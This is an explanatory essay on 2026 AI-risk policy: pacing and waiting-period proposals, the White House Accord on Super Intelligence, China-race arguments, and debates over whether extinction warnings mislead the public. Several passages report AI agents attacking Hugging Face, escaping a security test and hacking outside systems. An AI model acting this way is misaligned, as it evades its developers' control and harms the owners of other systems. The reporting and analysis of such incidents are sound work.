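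Eli Lifland's AI Futures Project, a group that models the path to superintelligence, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because people and AI systems continue to look for better methods while pretraining is delayed, and the next model will benefit from whatever they find.

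A waiting period does more, since it keeps the newest model out of the research itself. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran their own calculations for the 14-day rule and for the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

| Measure | Lifland's median delay | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
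|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining one model | 2 to 3 days | No estimate |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of figures are not independent. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is high. But if the model is roughly right, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Researchers would keep using the best model they already had, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon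 who slows from 90 km/h to 85 instead of stopping.

Six weeks may still matter commercially when rivals are so close behind, and Anthropic has given up time before. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos, its most powerful line of models, from February to June and had probably lost much of its lead of several months.

Tech Trenches is otherwise scathing, objecting that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. The company had also already told investors, in a share filing of 26 October, that it was delaying a new model for more than a month. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could answer part of these objections. WPXI reports that the evaluation nonprofit METR has already reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed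 its staff, and that it estimated the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Discussing an earlier slowdown by Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions".

### Proposals to bind every company

Amodei does not think voluntary steps are enough. His second essay, which followed the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, outlines a law with five parts:

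- Companies would assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
- Regulators would stop the training or release of models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

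Dario Amodei wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even if they comply, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

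They want a limit because they think even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand, NDTV Profit reports. Similarly, Roy and Toscano would distrust even an obedient superintelligence. Altman said that society would have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model predicts a passage of *n* words one at a time and gives the actual words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ".

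According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki, who had suggested the measure a week earlier, admits that it is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Constantin points out that the proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would enforce it and what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman would rely on standards agreed among the companies, while Amodei would rely on law, which at least gives somebody the power to refuse.

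### Coxon's answer

Coxon had expected people to ask why anyone would build something they thought could kill everyone. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalized the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He called accepting this race a "hubristic gamble." He argued that nobody should try to solve alignment quickly without extraordinary confidence that there was no better option, and he thought there was one, because the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable. He also objected to a private company making the decision for everyone. He told Axios that fear of rivals could go too far and sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

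A hypothetical example illustrates his disagreement with Amodei. In it, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads, 20% if a careless one does, and 2% if there is a coordinated slowdown. If the careful company drops out to campaign for a slowdown and has a probability *q* of success, the risk is 2% × *q* + 20% × (1 − *q*), which is below 10% only when *q* is above about 56%. If the risk with the careful company in the lead were 18% instead, dropping out would be better whenever *q* is above about 11%. The case for staying in the race therefore depends on the careful company being much safer than its rivals and on coordination being unlikely.

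Amodei hopes to avoid the choice by leading the field while campaigning for coordination. This could work, since Altman followed his example on evaluators within days. But it could also make an agreement harder to reach, because a company that stays in front gives the others a reason to speed up. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race on safety, but he thinks it also draws them into a race to superintelligence. He calls the safety standard it sets "woefully inadequate".

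If the rival that would take over from a more cautious company is a careless American one, a law binding all American companies would remove the problem. Such a law would not bind Chinese companies, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. On that estimate, the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it.

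Mowshowitz also doubts Amodei's promise to stop if nobody could build AI safely. He complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe superintelligence is possible or how he would find out if he were wrong. Hubinger, whose job is to make safe superintelligence possible, says there is no plan for it yet. Even if he is right, that wouldn't trigger the promise, because not knowing how to do something is different from believing that it can't be done. Anthropic could therefore continue until it trains a superintelligence, still without a plan, and not break the promise.

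## The case for keeping ahead of China and leaving safety to companies

President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and the administration's technology officials oppose the industry-wide slowdown that Amodei and Altman want. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, have dismissed the fear of extinction since 2025. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, have backed the administration's preference for letting companies police themselves.

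Their reasons don't depend on one another. A person can oppose an American halt because of China while believing extinction is a real possibility, or oppose it because the danger seems imaginary without ever thinking about China.

### The race with China

Johnson told CNN on the weekend before the Pro-Human Assembly that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," WKAR reports. Trump has treated American leadership in AI as a birthright. When he presented his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he spoke of a future that "belongs to America, always has belonged to America", according to Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*.

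Even the MIRI writers concede that an American law would not bind Chinese companies and that the closest of them might catch up in about six months. A longer moratorium would therefore give up the American lead. This argument holds even if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics fear, because Americans would still face the danger, but a foreign company would be building it under a government they cannot vote out.

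The strength of the argument depends on how long the delay lasts and how much of it China would share. Suppose the American lead is six months and a law delays American companies by *d* months. As Casar argues, the law would slow Chinese companies too, by some fraction *f* of *d*. The remaining lead is 6 − (1 − *f*) × *d*. If *f* is zero, a one-year halt erases the lead after six months. If *f* is a half, the lead runs out just as the halt ends, and if *f* is three quarters, three months of it remain. It is hard to measure *f*, but ChinaTalk's estimates suggest it isn't small.

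The same calculation gives a different result for milder measures. A 60-day waiting period, which Gould and Bostock estimate would cause about four months of delay, would leave America two months ahead if *f* is zero and four months ahead if *f* is a half. So the China argument is strong against a long moratorium that America imposes on itself and much weaker against a short wait. Johnson used it against both. He also told CNN that if Congress "just races in" with an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", although such a session might have produced nothing stricter than compulsory safety tests.

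Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has argued more broadly that leading in AI itself makes the country safer. He told The Wall Street Journal, according to InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026), that leadership would help the United States deal with risks from its adversaries, and that both known and unknown risks increase when America is not ahead. His argument is persuasive for misuse, because a country with the best models can look for weaknesses in its own defenses before an enemy does. Leading helps much less with loss of control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the companies in the lead.

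A treaty would avoid Johnson's objection because it would bind China too, but the administration has shown little support for international rules. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarizes part of Kratsios's speech in New Delhi that February as "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". A government could reject a worldwide regulator and still make a deal with Beijing, as the United States did with Moscow over missiles. But officials who rule out both an American halt and any international one cannot blame China alone when no halt happens.

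### The charge of fear-mongering

Trump went further than the China argument in his "hoax" post of 14 September, writing that the only guardrail AI needs "is a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", WKAR reports. He has also blamed "negative forces" for concern about AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Sacks made his "fear-mongering" charge in October 2025, after an Anthropic executive warned of AI's dangers. Transformer reported that Kratsios had also recently dismissed AI's "existential risk".

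There is a serious case behind these remarks. Every probability of extinction is a judgment, and insiders' judgments differ widely. Hubinger put the probability at "more than 10%" and Williams at 70%, though they work in the same industry and have seen much of the same evidence. A legislator who acts on either number is therefore acting partly on one person's temperament. The Chinese competitors that concern Johnson, by contrast, already exist, and anyone can test their models.

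Wide disagreement is a reason to distrust a figure of 70%, but it's also a reason to distrust a figure near zero, which "hoax" implies. The suggestion that companies spread fear for their own benefit is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's leaked share prospectus. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the prospectus warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company trying to sell shares has little reason to frighten buyers. The warning is not strong evidence of danger either, because lawyers list every risk that a shareholder might later sue over.

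Trump's conduct suggests that he accepts part of the concern. Fifteen days after the hoax post, he signed an agreement in which companies promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. These incidents fall far short of extinction, but they do show AI acting outside its makers' control.

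### What a delay would cost

The administration's supporters can also argue that if AI is going to cure diseases, slowing its development means more people will die before the cures arrive. Trump has called the technology "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet" and said that it would improve the lives of all Americans. In a statement quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the White House promised achievements "across science, medicine, and nearly every other domain of human endeavor".

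Suppose a year's delay caused a million deaths by slowing medical progress. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or one in 8,000. Anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate, and thinks a year of safety research would do any good, will expect a reduction well above that. Counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller still. The argument from medical progress is therefore weak on its own. It succeeds if the chance of extinction is tiny, as Trump believes, or if an American delay would do nothing to reduce it because China would carry on, as Johnson believes.

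Some proposals would give up fewer of AI's benefits than this calculation assumes. The October 2025 statement would forbid only superintelligence, so hospitals and drug companies could keep using and improving weaker systems. Supporters of a ban would have to show that those systems could deliver most of the cures. The administration, meanwhile, has not yet convinced the public that they will share in the benefits. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected the opposite.

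### The danger of a bad law

Some opponents of a halt would accept some rules but think Congress would write the wrong ones. Johnson says he supports guardrails. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), criticizes "onerous regulations" and the cost of complying with differing state laws, which Trump has tried to override. MeriTalk reports that Kratsios told the New Delhi summit he favors regulating AI sector by sector. Under that approach, the officials who already approve medical devices would judge an AI that reads X-rays, and banking regulators would oversee an AI that approves loans.

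The recent history of AI gives this view some support. The open letter of March 2023 proposed a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. If Congress had made that threshold permanent, the law would now cover many ordinary products, and companies would be spending money on paperwork for models that nobody fears. Officials who know medicine or banking may also write better rules for their own fields than a new agency would.

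But no sector's regulator is responsible for what happens inside an AI company before it sells anything. OpenAI's agent escaped during a security test, not while it was reading X-rays or approving loans. Sector-by-sector rules cover how AI is used, so they do little to address the fear of extinction, which is mostly about AI itself.

Clayton proposes developing safeguards through discussion between government and industry. He gave the example of the risk models used in finance, which InfoCom reports he credited to work with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Clayton chaired the SEC in Trump's first term. The example is awkward for his side because those agencies can inspect and punish banks and brokers, and no federal agency has comparable powers over the training of AI models.

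The administration's first attempt at this kind of cooperation was also secretive. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an August meeting at the White House was meant to end confusion about the system, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy that the rules stayed private. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without access to the rules, outsiders could not tell whether they were any better than the ones Congress might have written.

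### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration's next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was public. Trump and six executives signed the accord, which has one page of promises and one page of signatures, on 29 September. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. By December the White House was listing Musk's company as SpaceX. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the heads of AMD and Palantir attended the meeting without signing.

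The Accord's name is misleading. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the Accord covers the models that companies are already training and selling. Its signatories have not necessarily agreed on how to handle machines that surpass people at nearly everything.

Trump posted the text of the Accord on Truth Social, his social network, and The Western Journal quotes most of it. The Accord's central promise is four "layers of controls and audits". It has no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those deadlines.

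| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed to in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
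| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Amodei had asked for several of these measures and signed the Accord, but he told reporters that it was only "a start", Basu reports. Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

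No part of the Accord is enforceable as law. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but companies face no penalty for breaking it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and sets no common testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and perhaps how. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce the Accord indirectly, since it can pursue companies that deceive consumers and a broken public promise can be a deception. But the Accord's promises are so general that a breach would be hard to prove.

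*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, raises another legal problem. Competitors who meet regularly to agree on standards risk breaking antitrust law, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over their alleged coordination to "pace" development. A statute could permit the companies to cooperate on safety, but the Accord can't, so leaving safety to companies may limit what they dare to do together.

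The administration has partly followed up. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with more than $45 billion in assets, and that Michael was an executive at Uber. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Clayton has said it will also review existing law and discuss possible action by Congress.

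The December meeting gave outsiders the first dates they can use to judge the companies. The wording leaves the companies some room, since their boards' committees only "will aim" to meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan adds that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

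### Who has to be trusted

Voluntary promises depend on the people who make them, and most Americans do not trust the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% said they had no trust at all in these leaders and 29% said "not so much", a total of 74%. Only 3% had a lot of trust and 21% had some. Quinnipiac released the figures the day after the signing, so they reflect the companies' existing reputation rather than public reaction to the Accord. In the same poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

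Trump's offer to use his own judgment as the guardrail does not solve the problem. In another Quinnipiac result, reported in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Tổng thống Mỹ đổi tên AI thành "siêu trí tuệ"*, 25% of respondents approved of his handling of AI, fewer than approved of his handling of the economy or of China. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump's response unserious, saying he had answered the companies' own warnings by renaming the technology and asking them to regulate themselves.

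On the day of the signing, Basu reports, The New York Times gave the doubters a specific reason for doubt by revealing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team, the Accord's second layer, can't do much if executives ignore it. President Biden had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, and the hacking incidents happened anyway. Nobody can know whether there would have been more incidents without those commitments.

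Supporters of the Accord reasonably reply that its outer layers exist because insiders sometimes fail. HotHardware's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* explains that audit results would go straight to the board's committee, bypassing management, so an executive could not simply bury a warning. Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that the technology will work as intended. Others in the industry praised the Accord as flexible, since companies can adapt it as AI changes, without red tape. Huang, sitting beside Trump, said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Johnson, also at the lunch, made much the same point.

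Companies do have commercial reasons to keep such promises, because customers will leave a supplier whose agents break into other people's computers. This incentive works best for harm that customers can see and that a company survives to pay for. It is far too small for extinction, because a company can lose at most its own value, even if that is the $2 trillion or more envisaged in Anthropic's prospectus, while everyone else would lose their lives. A rival that takes a little more risk may also win the customers in the meantime, so the competition that Johnson gives as a reason not to slow American companies down is also a reason to doubt that they will police themselves.

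Outside auditors could make up for some of this, since people need to rely less on a company's word if someone independent has checked it. But the reports the Accord describes go to each company's own board, and it does not commit the companies to sharing them with the government or the 74%.

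## The case that extinction talk misleads the public

Trump and Sacks accuse AI companies of frightening people but trust the same companies to police themselves. Other critics, many of them on the left, distrust both the companies' warnings and their promises. They make two separate complaints about talk of extinction. The first is that it benefits AI companies by advertising their products, helping to sell shares or bringing in rules that suit the largest of them. The second is that it draws attention away from problems such as discrimination, fraud and surveillance. Evidence for one complaint does little to support the other, because a sincere warning could still crowd out those problems and a cynical one might not.

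### Warnings as advertising

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction help sell AI, because a technology that could kill everyone must be very powerful, and customers pay for powerful technology. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, make a version of this argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They think that predictions of doom and of abundance both exaggerate what the software can do, and that the companies selling it profit from both.

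Coxon's resignation revived the charge that extinction talk misleads the public. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to list their shares. The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx made the accusation under the headline *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*.

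The timing of Anthropic's warning about recursive self-improvement fits a commercial motive. In June 2026 Fortune pointed out that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public just as it published the warning. But warnings about AI's dangers are much older than the listings. Amodei signed the extinction statement in May 2023, the same month Hinton said he had left Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. A coming share sale might explain why a company repeats a warning, but it doesn't explain why its founders gave the warning years earlier.

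Hall's reaction also fits the charge poorly, because she pleaded with investors not to put money into a company with such values. But Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* describes investors rushing to buy into Anthropic despite everything Amodei had said. The investor Paul Kedrosky, interviewed there, compared the shares to "the last plane out of Saigon", a final chance to make money before something worse happened. Fear and demand can therefore go together, but this doesn't show that fear caused the demand, since the same people might have bought just as eagerly from a company that never mentioned extinction.

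Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, makes a more careful case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio accepts that the danger may be real but thinks the warnings sell AI anyway, "intentional or not". Coxon's insistence that the fear was genuine doesn't refute this, because Serazio's claim is about the effect of the warnings, not the motive behind them.

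His own research gives some reason to doubt the effect, at least on ordinary customers. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If companies believed that fear of extinction sold subscriptions, they would presumably use it in some of their advertisements. Investors and corporate buyers may respond to a different pitch.

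Critics have produced no evidence that the warnings bring in money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the surge in funding for generative AI, which grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. The paper is not neutral, since Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge, because its success could have attracted investors and alarmed the public at the same time.

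Most Americans don't accept the charge either. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026, only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). This is evidence of how people received the warnings, not of the leaders' motives.

### What it costs to give a warning

If Coxon had given his warning for advantage, we would expect him to have benefited, and he didn't obviously do so. He gave up unvested shares, and strangers attacked him. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) describes other people's false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, so Marcus had no stake in defending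 him. Supporters of rapid AI development also saw the resignation as part of an organized plan for stricter rules, according to *Τζέικομπ Κόξον* on the Greek site Newsit.

In a 2024 complaint to the SEC, cited by Swoboda and colleagues, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. The company would have had little reason to do this if it saw its employees' fears as good publicity. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

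This evidence is stronger for employees than for executives. A chief executive who says some future system might end the world makes the company sound important, whereas an engineer who says this year's model broke out of its test invites a lawsuit. A company could therefore welcome the executive's warning and suppress the engineer's. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. That suggests fear grows with knowledge, but senior employees also tend to own more shares.

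Even a sincere warning can be wrong. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have failed. Josh Marshall, who edits the left-leaning news site Talking Points Memo, asks in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* where industry employees get their probabilities of extinction. He compares their numbers to the pitches young founders make to venture capitalists, who fund ten wild plans in the hope that one works. But he thinks critics on the left who reflexively say "they're just trying to scare us" are indulging their own assumptions. He takes the recent warnings as evidence of a less dramatic problem, which is that developers are building fast systems that often do things nobody intended.

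### Rules that suit the largest companies

Another version of the charge is that fear leads to licenses and compulsory tests that only giant companies can afford. *DI artėja prie Nobelio premijos lygio*, an article in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, reports that supporters of faster development, including political figures, have accused Anthropic of stirring up alarm to influence regulation. Anthropic denies it. Bannon, who wants strict regulation, suspects something similar.

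If a license cost $20 million a year in audits, lawyers and staff, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it. A startup with $20 million in revenue would spend everything it earned, and would close or sell itself to the larger company.

But the size of this effect depends on the rule. A law that applies only above a high level of revenue or computing power does not affect the startup. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would affect companies that are improving the best models, and the MIRI treaty would end much of their business. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on catastrophic risk aimed at the largest models partly because it might burden the state's AI companies, as Swoboda and colleagues note. The charge is therefore a good reason to read a licensing bill closely, but it does little to show that companies want a ban.

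### The complaint about present harms

The argument that extinction talk distracts from AI's present harms was already common in 2023, when *Nature* made it in an editorial and Bender and Hanna made it in *Scientific American*. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called talk of extinction a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on existing problems, including misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy.

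Such problems are often dull to describe. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Patients could have died because of these errors, even though no superintelligence was involved. The developers had trained the tool partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, a clue that appears only after someone has spotted the illness.

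Marcus and Ball repeated the charge within a week of Coxon's resignation, and Marcus wrote that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies had made AI's real harms worse. In October, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *Expert Comment* that the public should demand more than promises of growth from companies that warn about their own technology.

Talk of extinction could lead readers to worry less about biased software, editors to drop stories about it, legislators to spend hearings on something else, and funders to move grant money elsewhere. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

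Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction has drawn attention away from AI's other harms on a large scale. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings, around the time he vetoed the catastrophe bill. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also argue that worry about one AI danger can spread to others. They concede some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

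Their examples come from 2024 and earlier, when Washington discussed extinction much less. The evidence since then has been mixed. Critics can cite the White House Accord, which singles out cyber, biological and chemical dangers, while defenders can cite the Pro-Human Declaration, which calls for a ban on superintelligence and also makes many demands about present harms.

Campaigners may also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* describes a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and extinction came last in every demographic group. If these results hold, extinction talk may waste campaigners' time without drawing much attention away from other AI issues.

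### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

The best direct evidence on distraction comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 more Americans on 13 June. All came from Prolific, a website whose members take part in studies, and the samples were balanced by ideology and gender.

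Each experiment randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all the items, which came from real news, in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

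Everyone then rated AI's dangers. The first experiment asked what harms AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so the second experiment asked about each separately, and the third asked all three questions. The table gives the average change among people who read the extinction headlines.

| What people rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
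|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | Not reported | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale | Not reported | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | Not reported | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale (could be chance) | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale (could be chance) |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened | Not reported | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale (borderline) | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale (could be chance) |

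The extinction headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing catastrophe. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it.

One result does support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false findings even if no headline had any effect. After they corrected for this, the probability of such a drop arising by chance was 5.1%, just over the threshold. The third and largest experiment found no drop, which makes chance the likelier explanation.

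The researchers had no obvious wish to defend the safety movement. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hoes referring to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. The post's author found the phrase obnoxious but took it as a sign that any bias the researchers had was against the movement.

These samples, like other opt-in samples, are a poor guide to how many Americans worry about each danger, but random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair. A bigger limitation is that people read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. The ratings are also rather crude, since people on average gave existential and immediate harms about the same score for impact, which is odd if they were imagining human extinction.

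The experiments could not test what happens in a newsroom or a legislature. Participants could read about extinction and still worry about bias as much as before. But an editor has one front page and a committee can hold only so many hearings, so stories and hearings about extinction can displace those about discrimination even if everyone cares about both. To measure this, researchers would have to count stories, hearings and grants before and after extinction became a major subject. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes claimed only that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems.

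No replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. According to the 2026 review of anthropomorphism, the result weighs against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but the effect on institutions, funding and regulators remains open. The experiments predate Coxon's resignation, and their five rewritten headlines from 2024 were probably much less frightening than an Anthropic scientist putting the chance of extinction above 10%.

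### AI as normal technology

Attention to extinction is a distraction only if the danger is small. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the fullest argument that the danger is small. In the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, "normal" means comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge.

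"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing AI methods from building products with them and from people slowly learning to use those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganized their workers around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The paper argues that even a very capable new model would have to be built into products and adopted before it could change the economy, which would give people time to react.

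Their reasons for doubting extinction are more specific:

- **Power matters more than intelligence.** MIRI's writers assume that a capable enough system will gain power, so everything depends on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would stop it from gaining power, using audits, limited access and automatic shutoffs.
- **Dangerous systems would fail easier tests first.** In a standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips consumes the whole world to make more of them. A robot that took orders so literally would steal paperclips from a shop long before anyone gave it a factory, and its owners would shut it down.
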